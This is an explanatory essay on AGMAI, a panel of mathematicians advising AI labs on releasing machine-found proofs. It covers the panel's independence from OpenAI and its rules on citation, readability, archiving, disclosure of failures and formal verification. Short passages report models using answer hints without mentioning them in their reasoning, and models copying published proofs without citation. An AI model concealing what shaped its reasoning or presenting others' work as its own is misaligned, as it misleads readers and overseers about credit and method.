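This exclusion is understandable, because advice on pace would have required OpenAI to show outsiders what its models could do and what it planned next. But it makes the group's advice on release harder to follow. By OpenAI's count, the model had been solving about four problems a day. If searching the literature, rewriting the proofs and checking the formal statements with enough care limited the company to releasing two a day, its backlog of unpublished proofs would grow by about 60 a month. OpenAI could reduce the backlog by taking less care, putting more people and computers to work on the papers, or attempting fewer problems.

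OpenAI had not asked the group about attempting fewer problems, but it had accepted that members could give unsolicited advice. They raised the matter in the opening paragraph of their September recommendations, where they asked labs to stop testing advanced problems on internal models.

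## How far the group is independent of OpenAI

The group's request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models is good evidence that its nine members make up their own minds, because OpenAI had no reason to welcome it. But a panel can reach its own conclusions and still depend on a company for information. Some newspaper readers also first heard of AGMAI as something OpenAI had set up.

### How the group came about

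Everybody involved agrees that OpenAI started the process by approaching some of the members about a board. AGMAI wrote in its announcement that its members chose an independent group instead "in agreement with OpenAI".

Wood gave a blunter account in an interview with The Harvard Crimson that day. The newspaper reported that the mathematicians OpenAI approached had declined and organized on their own. She thought an independent group would be "much better positioned" to serve mathematicians' needs. Hairer wrote his account a day later, partly to correct what he called "a torrent of misinformation". He added that OpenAI had not contacted every member, and that only the nine members take part in the group's conversations.

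*OpenAI se apoya en un grupo de matemáticos de élite* (Europa Press, 2026) simplified the story, reporting that OpenAI had announced the formation of AGMAI. Its headline described the company as leaning on elite mathematicians after the Navier–Stokes controversy, with little indication that the mathematicians had turned down OpenAI's own proposal.

"Declined" and "in agreement" can both be accurate if the mathematicians refused to sit on a company board and suggested an independent group, which OpenAI accepted. But the announcement's wording would also fit a longer negotiation in which OpenAI had some say in the group's form. The Ukrainian site Internetua relayed a report in The Verge that some mathematicians, including a member of AGMAI, had described the group's creation as confusing.

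OpenAI's agreement was probably less important than it sounds. The nine professors could have formed a group and posted recommendations online without the company's permission, but they needed its cooperation to learn anything about the unpublished results or to have some hope that it would act on their advice.

OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are less obvious. The company already employed mathematicians, and Jérôme Buzzi, who commented under Hairer's post, pointed out that AI companies could easily have hired more academics to help them meet academic standards. Such employees could have explained how to cite earlier work as well as any outside panel, but their advice would not have been independent of OpenAI.

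### Independence of mind and independence in appearance

Auditors have dealt with a similar difficulty for much longer, because a company pays the firm that checks its accounts and investors still have to trust the result. *Independence and Objectivity*, a Governance Authority glossary entry for internal auditors, defines independence as freedom from conditions that could bias the work. Independence in this sense depends on how an organization arranges its reporting lines. Objectivity is up to each person, and the entry defines it as a state of mind that considers everything relevant to the task and nothing else.

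The international ethics code for accountants, which the professional body ACCA reprints in *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), uses the word "independence" for two things. Auditors have independence of mind if no improper influence affects their conclusions. They have independence in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider who knew the circumstances would be unlikely to think that improper influence had affected their conclusions. ICAEW (2026), the body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tells its members to imagine the same outsider whenever they assess a threat to their ethical principles.

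An auditor whose sister is the client's finance director may lack independence in appearance even after examining the accounts scrupulously. An auditor with no connection to the client may still approve bad accounts out of admiration for the chief executive.

The imaginary outsider is assumed to know the facts, so a misleading headline does not count against anybody. But real outsiders know only what somebody has disclosed, so an adviser who discloses little may fail to convince them even if the advice is honest.

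AGMAI certifies nothing, so these codes do not apply to it. The auditors' approach is still useful because nobody can inspect the motives of nine mathematicians. A reader can instead ask who controls the things a company might use to influence them.

### Who started it and who chooses the members

OpenAI started the process. That does not rule out independence, since companies also approach their own auditors, but it does affect who was likely to join the group. OpenAI presumably approached mathematicians it thought would talk to it, and had little reason to approach anyone who refuses all contact with AI labs. The people it chose then invited the rest, so the full group may partly reflect OpenAI's initial preference.

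The effect cannot have been very strong, because the group includes Hairer, who had signed the medallists' statement. OpenAI ended up taking advice from one of its public critics, whether the company or another member first approached him.

The group's membership can now change without OpenAI's consent, according to iXBT's report of the company's description of the arrangement. OpenAI therefore cannot dismiss a member who annoys it or add a friendlier one. This matters more than who made first contact, because advisers have a reason to hold back in every disagreement if the client can dismiss them, but not if the client merely approached them first.

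### Who pays

AGMAI's members "do not accept payment for this work", and OpenAI also says it does not pay them. Mathematicians had reason to ask about money because they had recently worked on a project without knowing that OpenAI was paying for it.

The project was FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems that the research group Epoch AI assembled to test AI models. OpenAI used it to demonstrate its o3 model in December 2024. The model scored a little over 25%, while earlier models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and, Fortune (2025) reported, had apparently told Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day of the demonstration. A contractor for Epoch AI complained publicly that mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about the funding.

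People who had believed it was an outside test found out afterwards who had paid for it, and had to reconsider a result they could not check themselves, even though the problems may have been good and the score fair. AGMAI avoided this by addressing payment in its first announcement.

The group's promise covers only "this work", however, so a member could keep the promise and still have a research grant, a consultancy or free computing time from an AI lab. When AGMAI launched, its website didn't declare members' other ties to AI companies or say how the group was funded. An outsider who wants to rule out such ties therefore has to check the careers of all nine members, though the omissions are not evidence of hidden money.

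### What the Institute provides

The Institute for Advanced Study, rather than OpenAI, supports the unpaid group's work. Hairer wrote that this support had so far mainly concerned IT, legal matters and communications. OpenAI could easily have provided the same help, but its communications staff could then have softened the group's press statements.

AGMAI's website links to a list of projects at the Institute's Jonathan M. Nelson Center for Collaborative Research. The Institute created the Center to provide funding, space, infrastructure and expertise for projects too big for one scholar or institution. Hairer mentioned only practical help, however, so it is unclear whether AGMAI has a budget.

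The Center's varied projects in 2025 included the study of finds from Lyttos, an ancient city in Crete, and a workshop on what makes a mathematical proof satisfying, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Jonathan M. Nelson Center for Collaborative Research*. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo and the mathematician Akshay Venkatesh planned the workshop for 10 to 15 people. One of their questions was how to select proofs that support human intuition when machines produce many that people cannot understand. So people at the Institute were interested in AGMAI's subject more than a year before OpenAI asked anybody for advice.

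The Institute has an advantage as host because it does not depend on one company's contracts. The Science Philanthropy Alliance, which promotes private funding of basic research, attributes the Institute's impartiality to philanthropic support and a steady income from its endowment. With this funding, the Institute can let the group offend OpenAI. Philanthropy alone does not guarantee this freedom, because donors have interests too, but an endowment provides income whether or not donors are pleased.

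### Ties to AI companies

The Institute has a documented tie to Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, support the AI for Math Initiative. In *Accelerating discovery with the AI for Math Initiative*, Eugénie Rives, a senior director at Google DeepMind, named the Institute, Imperial College London and the Simons Institute at Berkeley among its five founding partners. The partners get funding and access to Google's systems, including AlphaProof and the most capable version of Gemini at the time, dig.watch reported in *Top institutes team up with Google DeepMind to spearhead AI-assisted mathematics*.

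Four of AGMAI's nine members hold posts at these partner institutions: De Lellis and Witten at the Institute for Advanced Study, Hairer at Imperial and Srivastava at the Simons Institute. This does not show that any of the four received money or used the systems, because large institutions take part in many programmes that do not involve most of their professors.

Four members' work for Google could still matter if Google asked for advice, since AGMAI does not advise only OpenAI. Suppose Google asked how to release a hundred proofs, and the group recommended milder conditions than it had given OpenAI. People would soon notice the connection. AGMAI addressed its September recommendations to all labs, which partly protects it because anyone can compare later advice with them.

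Some members have worked more directly with AI companies' products or results. Vakil and his co-authors used Gemini for a proof, and Wood helped write up OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. Wood's work is the closest known tie between a member and OpenAI, but she still criticized AI output a few months later. De Lellis might be inclined against OpenAI, because he has written papers with Buckmaster, who accuses the company of treating him unfairly.

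These ties are hard to avoid in a small field. A panel whose members had never used an AI model, worked on an AI-generated proof or written a paper with somebody in a dispute would avoid them but know much less about the problem. The usual remedy is to declare the ties so that readers can decide how much they matter.

Rules on declaring interests can also miss conflicts. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) criticized the minimum conditions for independent tests of AI models set out by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that do such tests. He found that the conditions' check on employment overlooked recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He gave the example of an invented evaluator, Andy, whose sister runs an AI company and offers him four times his salary while he is testing its model. Andy also worries that the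 company will never invite him back if his report isn't glowing.

A job offer would probably influence AGMAI's members less, since they are senior professors who could presumably have gone into industry already if they had wanted to. Andy's worry about being invited back fits their situation better.

### Who sets the agenda and who controls the information

OpenAI's results determined the group's first task and made it urgent. The company had the proofs and could publish them whenever it liked, so advice that arrived a month later might have been useless.

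The members had some freedom within that task, since they could offer unsolicited advice. In its September recommendations, AGMAI treated OpenAI's request as one case of a general problem and wrote rules for every lab.

The members have much less control over what information they receive than over what they say. The terms that OpenAI announced allow them to advise, comment and publish, but none of the terms iXBT listed gives them a right to see anything. Under those terms, OpenAI chooses whether to show them a proof, a list of problems or a record of how the model worked.

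This can affect advice even if everyone is honest. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 open problems and solves 100, and the company shows its advisers only the 100 solutions. The advisers might reasonably conclude that the model can solve most problems of this kind and recommend emergency measures for the whole field. If they also saw the 900 failures, they might recommend less drastic measures. AGMAI seems to have recognized this risk, because it asked labs that release many results to say how many comparable problems their models had failed to solve.

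The same limit keeps the group out of the dispute about Navier–Stokes. Its members would need OpenAI's training records, and somebody who could interpret them, to find out whether the company's model had learned from Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts. Nobody has given AGMAI that job, and its independence would not help it answer the question without the records.

Because OpenAI controls what information the group sees, it can also discourage criticism without threatening or dismissing anyone, and Bak-Coleman thinks rules on independence cannot fully prevent this. Suppose the company shows the members its next batch of results in confidence, and they then publish a harsh assessment of how it treats mathematicians. OpenAI could show them less next time. The members would know this before they wrote the assessment, and some of them might soften it to keep their access.

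For now this pressure is probably weak. The September recommendations concern citations, readable proofs and the like, and the members could have written nearly all of them without seeing any results. The pressure would grow if the group began to advise on particular proofs, as OpenAI said it wanted, because the group would then need the company's help to do its work. Requests from other labs would reduce the pressure somewhat, because the group could lose one source of information and still have others.

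### What the members may publish

The members may comment publicly on OpenAI's effect on mathematics, and Hairer says they have signed nothing that limits their speech except on confidential matters.

OpenAI listed the freedom to comment among its terms, but the nine mathematicians, all tenured or similarly senior, did not need its permission. They could criticize the company before it wrote any terms, and they can still do so if it withdraws them. Only a signed agreement would have restricted them, so Hairer's statement that there was no such agreement is better evidence of their freedom than OpenAI's permission is.

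Confidentiality is the exception, and Hairer did not explain who decides what is confidential or for how long. Some of it is easy to defend, because naming a solved problem could set off another race, and no company would share unpublished work with people who might post it immediately.

But the restriction covers the facts that a critic would need. Suppose a member reads an unpublished proof and recognizes the main idea from a colleague's paper, which OpenAI does not cite. The member can tell OpenAI to add the citation, and can complain in general terms about the labs' scholarship, as Hairer did, but cannot tell the colleague or name the proof as an example until OpenAI publishes it. If OpenAI never does, the member may have to keep quiet indefinitely.

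So the members can give any opinion they like but may not always be able to show the evidence for it. This had little effect on the September recommendations, which are based on published examples and a survey of mathematicians. But it would seriously handicap the group if they ever had to contradict OpenAI about an unpublished result.

### A council that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI already had an advisory panel of the kind the mathematicians turned down. The panel, announced in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), advises the company on how ChatGPT and its video product Sora affect people's emotions and mental health. OpenAI chose the council's members, most of whom are psychologists and other specialists in health or technology. They first met the company's teams in person, and OpenAI planned regular check-ins and further meetings on topics such as how a chatbot should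 behave in sensitive situations.

| | AGMAI | Expert Council |
|---|---|---|
| First move | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Choice of members | Mathematicians OpenAI approached, who invited the rest | OpenAI |
| Who takes part in discussions | The nine members | Council members and OpenAI staff |
| Where the advice appears | The group's own website | OpenAI describes examples of it |
| Final decision | OpenAI | OpenAI |

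*OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*, published by dig.watch, listed the council's eight original members. By June 2026 OpenAI's page named only six, without Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford. People leave committees for many ordinary reasons, and nothing suggests that OpenAI removed either of them. But when a company runs a panel, readers have to rely on the company to tell them why a member left.

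The council's members were willing to disagree with OpenAI. In January 2026 OpenAI briefed them on a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. They unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks, and one member used the phrase "sexy suicide coach".

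OpenAI later delayed the feature but continued to explore it, as Outlook Business reported in *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*. The council may have influenced the delay, but the company's age-detection system was also making mistakes, which would have been a reason to wait even if every adviser had supported the feature.

The council's members were evidently able to disagree with OpenAI, at least on this question, even though the company had picked them. But the public learned about their objection because The Wall Street Journal reported it. If nobody had talked to the newspaper, OpenAI could have launched adult mode and truthfully said that it had consulted its experts. AGMAI, by contrast, published its unwelcome request itself, so OpenAI could not have kept it private.

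### How much the September request proves

The request to stop testing is stronger evidence of the group's independence than a general promise, because it opposed something OpenAI was doing and wanted to continue. But the evidence is limited, because OpenAI could ignore the request without penalty and the members did not make their other advice conditional on it. They asked labs to stop, then explained in detail what the labs should do if they carried on. A company might tolerate a good deal of such criticism in exchange for useful advice.

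AGMAI wants labs to provide money, but it left the distribution to existing nonprofits. Distributing the money itself could have given the group real influence. But its members would then have had to choose among colleagues' applications while depending on labs to keep the fund going, and a lab unhappy with their advice could have cut the fund.

The members still have an interest, since they are mathematicians recommending that companies give money to mathematicians. Declaring this interest would not remove it. OpenAI does not share it, because OpenAI would be paying.

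On this evidence, there is little reason to think that OpenAI influenced the group's September recommendations. An informed outsider might still have doubts, mainly because of what the members have not disclosed. They could quickly publish a list of their ties to AI companies, and they could publish the terms of their confidentiality agreement without revealing anything it protects. Saying what OpenAI had shown them would be harder, since the company might object, but even stating whether they had read any of the proofs would help people judge advice about particular results.

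## The group's rules for releasing AI-generated results

AGMAI's rules for releasing a proof depend mainly on whether anybody understands it yet. Mathematicians expect a paper's authors to understand its argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. In the September recommendations, AGMAI called this one of the field's most important norms. It added that people can now obtain a proof by prompting an AI model, without meeting any of these conditions.

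### Papers with and without a human who understands them

If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI wants that person to follow the ordinary path of preprint, journal and talks, regardless of who or what found the proof. Vakil and his co-authors could presumably defend every line of the paper that Gemini helped them with, so it would follow the ordinary path.

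If nobody understands the paper, the lab should prepare and publish it under a set of technical rules, and then support the work of understanding it. The group wanted labs to release significant results "as soon as possible", so it did not tell them to hold each proof back until somebody understood it. That wait could be long. After the October release, the mathematician Henry Wilton counted at least 13 problems on OpenAI's list that he cared a lot about. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he expected checking and digesting their proofs to take months.

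AGMAI departed from the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* by allowing papers that nobody understands. The declaration makes human authors alone responsible for correctness. A paper that nobody understands has no author who could accept that responsibility, so AGMAI gives the duties to the lab. A company can add a missing citation as well as any author can, but it cannot answer questions about the proof in person.

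AGMAI's wording leaves it a little unclear which results the new rules cover. The heading refers to papers "not yet understood by anybody", while the text below it refers to results that the people who prompted the model do not understand. Suppose OpenAI's staff had not understood the non-sofic group that their model found in the summer. Kun and Thom soon did, so the heading would have stopped applying to the paper, but the text below it would still have applied. The text gives the more practical test, because a lab knows whether its own staff understand a proof but cannot know whether someone elsewhere does.

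Nobody certifies that a mathematician "fully" understands a paper. Talks are probably the best check of understanding, because specialists in the audience will soon find out if the speaker has only memorized the argument.

AGMAI's rules on disclosing prompts, costs and failed attempts apply only to papers that nobody understands. If a model solved 100 problems out of 5,000, a lab could hire specialists to master the ten most impressive proofs, publish those in the ordinary way and never mention the 4,900 failures. The Leiden working group asks all authors to disclose their tools and computing resources, so a lab that also followed the declaration would at least have to name the model.

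### Citing earlier work

AGMAI wants the lab to search the literature for ideas related to those in each proof and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Mathematicians hold each other to the same standard, so somebody who rediscovers a lemma from 1974 cites the original paper after learning about it. The standard also avoids arguments about whether a model remembered an idea from its training data or reinvented it, which outsiders could rarely settle. The lab can add the citation without admitting that the model copied anything.

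First Proof, the test that Hairer and Srivastava helped to organize, had shown the need for such a rule. When the organizers tried the first ten questions on AI models in early 2026, the models produced confident proofs for all ten, but only two were correct. Scientific American reported that a proof nearly identical to one of those two already existed. The models' mathematics improved quickly after that, but their citations were still poor in the second round. Lauren Williams, another organizer, told Nature that every model's answers had an "egregious" lack of citations. Several models had solved one problem by adapting the published solution of a similar one. In places they had copied the earlier paper's phrases line by line, along with its notation, but they never cited it.

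The copied wording made the source easy to recognize. If the models had rephrased the argument, only someone who remembered the earlier paper would have recognized it. AGMAI also wants labs to have models rewrite their proofs in a conventional style, which could remove the phrases and notation that point to a source. A careful lab would therefore search the literature using the model's original output.

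A literature search takes some computing time and, if the lab does it well, some specialists' time. The lab may also get less credit, since a proof with 40 honest citations looks less original than the same proof with four. Neither the lab nor its critics can easily tell when a search is complete. The Leiden working group usefully suggests that authors who cannot attribute an idea satisfactorily should say so in the paper, but AGMAI did not adopt this suggestion. If a lab noted that it had found no source for Lemma 4, for example, readers would know where to look.

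### Rewriting proofs so that people can read them

The lab should also have a model write up each proof as a traditional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise theorem statements and proofs. AGMAI complained of papers so full of "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology" that hardly anybody can follow them. If the lab publishes a paper like that, every reader has to work out what it means separately. Wilton's first impression was that the quality of the October papers varied wildly.

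Rewriting takes a lab little effort, because it needs only another run of the model and somebody to look at the result. But a model that tries to make a proof read more smoothly may replace an awkward but correct step with a wrong one. A Lean proof that follows the earlier version will not reveal the mistake. AGMAI also suggests that labs release the model's initial output along with the rewritten version, and this risk is a good reason to do so. A reader who gets stuck on a suspiciously short paragraph could then look up the original.

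AGMAI accepts that models may not yet cite or explain as well as mathematicians do, and that people may have to finish this work after publication. It still expects labs to have their models do as much of it as the models can. Without that condition, a lab could publish raw output and blame the limits of its technology, even if one more prompt would have made the paper much better.

### An archive that no lab controls

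When a lab announces results, AGMAI wants it to deposit them promptly in scholarly repositories that no AI lab controls. The repositories should give each paper a permanent, citable identifier and record later changes. The Leiden working group put its declaration in one such archive, Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs.

Suppose a lab posts a proof only on its own website, and a mathematician relies on its Lemma 7 in her paper. The lab then finds a gap and replaces the file with a version that has a weaker Lemma 7. Her paper is now wrong, and anyone who follows her citation will think she misread the lemma. An archive that kept both versions would show what happened. It would also provide independent dates, which could matter in the next dispute over who proved something first.

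The group would particularly like an archive where readers can comment on papers. A reader who spots a missing citation could then point it out, so that others don't have to find it themselves.

Depositing a paper costs a lab almost no money, but the lab could no longer quietly delete an embarrassing paper or decide which comments to show.

AGMAI asks for less here than the Leiden working group, which wants mathematicians to insist on peer-reviewed publication and regards informal announcements as only a supplement. AGMAI recommends peer review for papers that somebody understands, but its rules for the initial release of other papers do not include it. This is probably realistic, because a referee who finds a gap needs an author who can respond, and journals could not find volunteers to referee hundreds of such papers at once. But a paper can then have a permanent identifier and a tidy introduction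 even though no specialist has read it.

In the same rule, AGMAI strongly recommends that labs stop treating mathematical results as marketing for their models. It's hard to say what would count as compliance, because any true statement that a model has solved a famous problem advertises the model, even if it appears only on the paper's title page. A lab could at least deposit its papers some time before promoting them, so that specialists can read them before journalists call.

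### Prompts, reasoning and cost

For each result, AGMAI asks the lab to publish the model's name, the prompts, the time the work took and its estimated cost. It also asks for the model's chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working through a problem, though the lab may summarize it.

The prompts show how much people contributed. One person might type only "prove this conjecture", while another might suggest a strategy, name a helpful paper and warn against an approach that fails. The resulting proofs could look the same, but the second person supplied part of the idea and deserves credit for it.

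Readers can use the time and cost of a result to judge whether anybody outside the lab could do the same thing. OpenAI's attempt on Navier–Stokes and other famous problems cost millions of dollars, which no mathematics department could pay. OpenAI said the October results took an average of roughly three hours of thinking each by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues converted this, "very very roughly", into $100 to $1,000 per result, which many departments could afford. The top of that range is ten times the bottom, so a dollar estimate from OpenAI would be much more useful.

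Labs have commercial reasons to keep their prompts and running costs private. A rival can easily copy a good prompt, and can learn something about a company's technology from what it costs to run.

AGMAI's list does not include the model's training data or a description of the system around the model. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, complained about both omissions the day after the October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) asked whether the model had written each proof in one go and then checked it with Lean, or had alternated between the two. A good summary of the reasoning would probably make that clear. Marcus also wanted to know about the training, because he thought nobody could otherwise tell whether the model's ability would extend beyond mathematics. Buckmaster also couldn't learn from the items on AGMAI's list whether OpenAI's model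 had trained on his drafts.

### Whether summarized reasoning is faithful

A summary of a model's reasoning can mislead if the chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the model, or if the summary leaves out part of the chain of thought.

Researchers have seen the first problem in experiments. In 2025, a team at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Models have changed a great deal since then, but something similar could happen in mathematics. A model might use a trick it learned from a particular paper during training and write only that "a standard argument" gives the next step. The omission might not be deliberate, since the model may have no record of where the trick came from.

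Leech and colleagues objected to OpenAI's use of the phrase "reasoning traces" for compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Such summaries tend to leave out dead ends, and a mathematician may learn more from a dead end than from the successful argument. For example, if two hours of work on the obvious approach showed why it fails, the explanation may be worth a paragraph in lecture notes.

Labs still have reason to summarize, since the full text can be enormous and competitors could use it to train their own models. AGMAI accepted this compromise by putting "summarized" in brackets in its rule.

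Readers can judge whether a proof is correct without the summary, so an unfaithful summary does more harm to judgments about credit and method. Readers can look up any earlier paper the summary names and compare the arguments, but they learn very little if it names none, and the lab still needs to search the literature.

### Formal proofs and their status

AGMAI wants labs to formalize proofs "as far as possible" and to follow the conventions that people who write formal proofs already use. Some are clerical, such as including copyright headers and a descriptive file called formalization.yaml. A more important one is providing a challenge file for a program called comparator, which reduces the risk that a formal proof establishes the wrong theorem.

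A challenge file contains the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs, with the word "sorry" where the proof would go. The lab supplies the finished proof separately. Comparator then checks that the proof establishes exactly the statement in the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. The specialist who checks the statement therefore only has to read the challenge file.

One of the October results shows how much reading this can save. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. In a 199-page paper, OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has real part above 7/8. According to Leech and colleagues, the formal statement of this theorem is only nine lines long. It uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, so the lab did not have to write its own. Leech and colleagues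 concluded that there was little room for rigging. A theorem about objects not yet in Mathlib would need new definitions, possibly hundreds of lines of them, and a mistake would be much harder to spot.

The group also suggests that labs include machine-readable data linking the statements in the paper to their formal counterparts. If a lab revised a paper and strengthened Theorem 2 in the text but not in the Lean code, for example, a reader could quickly find the mismatch.

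Formalizing the Navier–Stokes proof took only about a fifth as long as the search for it. A lab with enough computers can formalize many proofs at once, so 100 papers need not take 100 times as long as one. Some proofs will still be slow to formalize, especially in fields where Mathlib lacks the basic definitions. AGMAI lets a lab publish without a complete formal proof if waiting would cause "unacceptable delays", as long as the paper clearly states how much the lab has formalized.

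The group gives the example of a proof formalized "modulo standard results", which means that Lean takes some known theorems as given and checks everything else. Readers lose little if those theorems are in textbooks, but they lose much more if the theorems are new and unconfirmed. Another October paper concerns equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether an algorithm could tell which of these equations have solutions in fractions. The paper's 62-page answer depends on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote about them four days later. A Lean proof that assumed both would show only that the answer follows if they are true. A useful statement of a paper's status would therefore list every assumed theorem and who had checked it, which is more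 than AGMAI asks for.

### Counting the problems a model failed to solve

AGMAI wants any lab that releases a solution to document how it came to use AI on that problem. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, for example, began with a rumour about other people's progress, and the rule would require a lab to report that.

A lab that releases many results at once should also publish a document that lists them all and explains how the lab chose the problems. The document should say how many other problems of similar difficulty the models tried and failed to solve.

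Suppose two labs each announce that their model has solved 100 open problems. Lab A tried 110 problems and Lab B tried 5,000. Each attempt cost $500. Neither lab has formalized its proofs, and each relies on a checking process that wrongly accepts a proof for one in every 100 problems the model cannot solve.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Problems tried | 110 | 5,000 |
| Solutions announced | 100 | 100 |
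| Success rate | 91% | 2% |
| Total cost | $55,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Cost per announced solution | $550 | $25,000 |
| Wrong proofs to expect among the 100 | 0.1 | about 50 |

Both labs could issue the same impressive press release, but a doctoral student working on a similar problem should react very differently to each lab's result. If Lab A tries its model on her problem, the model will probably solve it, so she may want to choose another topic or use the model herself. Lab B's model would have about a 1 in 50 chance of solving it, so she could reasonably continue.

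She would also misjudge the cost of a solution if she did not know about the failures. Lab B could truthfully report that each solution took $500 of computing, but anyone who wanted another solution of the same kind would have to pay for about 50 attempts.

The least obvious difference is the number of wrong proofs. Lab A's model tries only about ten problems that it cannot solve, so its checkers have few chances to accept a wrong proof. Lab B's checkers are just as careful, but they have nearly 5,000 chances and accept about 50 wrong proofs, so about half of Lab B's announced solutions are false. A reader who knows how many problems a lab tried therefore also knows how much to trust its unformalized proofs. If both labs had complete Lean proofs of correctly formalized statements, this difference would disappear, but the others would remain.

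Reporting failures takes a lab very little work, since it already has the records, but can make an announcement much less impressive. Wilton thought that any serious scientific discussion of OpenAI's tools required knowing how the company had chosen its problems and how often it had failed.

### Who decides which problems are comparable

The lab decides which problems count as comparable, at least as AGMAI wrote the rule, and it could easily abuse this. Nobody knows exactly how hard an open problem is until somebody has solved it, and a model's failure on a problem is some evidence that the problem is harder than the ones it solved. Lab B could therefore argue that 4,890 of its 4,900 failures were on problems of a different order of difficulty, and report 100 solutions out of 110 comparable attempts, the same as Lab A.

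A lab can produce very different rates without being dishonest. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported, from the company's own description, that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues compared the 372 problems in the October release with that total, which gives a rate of about 9%, and contrasted this with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Both numbers could be correct, since the two sets of problems presumably differed.

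The number of solutions can be as hard to determine as the number of attempts. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems and solutions of special cases for another 27%. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate from 9% to about 6%.

AGMAI's rule also counts problems rather than runs, so if a model needs 200 runs to solve a problem, the lab can list it as one problem tried and one solved. Constantin reported that OpenAI said nearly every October paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But this describes only the runs that produced papers, and other agents might have tried the same problems and failed.

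Medical researchers have had a similar difficulty with drug trials, because a company could publish its successful trials and leave out the rest. They now register trials before they start. An AI lab could likewise choose its problems in advance and deposit a dated list with a learned society, sealed so that rivals would learn nothing from it. When the lab published its results, the society could open the list, and anybody could count the failures and judge which problems were comparable. Students would also benefit from seeing which problems the model had tried and failed to solve. AGMAI asks only for the number of failures and an account of how the lab chose its problems.

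### Publishing quickly and preparing carefully

AGMAI wants results released as soon as possible, but it also wants literature searches, readable papers, formal proofs and extensive documentation. It sets no deadline for any of these. It partly resolves the conflict by allowing formalization to come later, but it says labs should handle citations and exposition themselves rather than leave them to mathematicians afterwards.

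A single deadline would be hard to choose, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a lab has solved 100 problems, and five people are working on each one, unaware that it has been solved. If the lab takes two weeks to prepare its papers, those 500 people may lose up to 1,000 weeks of work in total, though they will learn something from trying. Suppose also that 20 people will read each paper, and that each needs an extra week if it is badly written. Publishing badly written papers immediately would waste 2,000 weeks, so the lab should take the two weeks. If only five people read each paper, publishing immediately would waste 500 weeks, so the lab should not wait.

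A lab will rarely know either number. It could ask specialists how many people are working on a problem, but asking would suggest that the lab had solved it.

Haste also leads to mistakes in the proofs. OpenAI corrected or withdrew some of its October papers, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026). Within four days, Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawn proofs and 14 repaired ones, together fewer than one in 20 of the results. They considered repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. But specialists had barely started reading by then, so the early count is a poor guide to how many mistakes they will eventually find.

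An archive that records every version makes such mistakes less harmful, because readers can see what changed and when. It does less for somebody whose work the lab forgot to cite. Most people will read the first version, or a news story about it, and few will return later to check for added references. If a lab has time only to search the literature or to improve its explanation before publishing, it should search the literature, since a clumsy explanation is just as easy to improve a month later.

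## Human understanding, funding and access to the models

A lab could follow all of these rules and still produce hundreds of tidy, well-cited papers that nobody understands. AGMAI wrote on its website that recent events raise urgent questions about "the long-term prospects for deep human understanding of mathematics". The September recommendations therefore also cover who should pay for that understanding and whether labs should produce such proofs at all.

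### What it takes to understand a proof

AGMAI comes closest to defining understanding in its norm that authors should grasp the argument, check it and take responsibility for it. Of these, a proof-checking program does only the checking. AGMAI adds that authors give talks about important work and answer colleagues' questions.

A short proof shows how checking a proof differs from understanding it. If √2 were a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then a² would equal 2b², so a would be even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b would be even too, and the fraction wouldn't be in lowest terms. Lean will accept this proof. Someone who understands it can also see, without starting again, that the same argument works for √3 and must fail for √4, which is 2. The proof relies on the fact that 2 divides a² only if it divides a. The same holds for 3 but not for 4, which divides 6² = 36 without dividing 6.

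For some verified proofs, nobody can answer questions of this kind. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to show that the whole numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and other researchers later confirmed it with a formally verified program. The three can explain how they split the problem into cases, and they take responsibility for the method. But if someone asks why the limit is 7,824 and not 10,000, they can only answer that the computer ruled out every colouring.

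So they understand how they got the proof but not, in any useful sense, why the theorem is true. AGMAI sorts papers by whether at least one mathematician fully understands them, and this one doesn't fit neatly into either group. Many AI-generated proofs will probably be similar, in that a few people can follow the overall plan but nobody has mastered the middle 80 pages.

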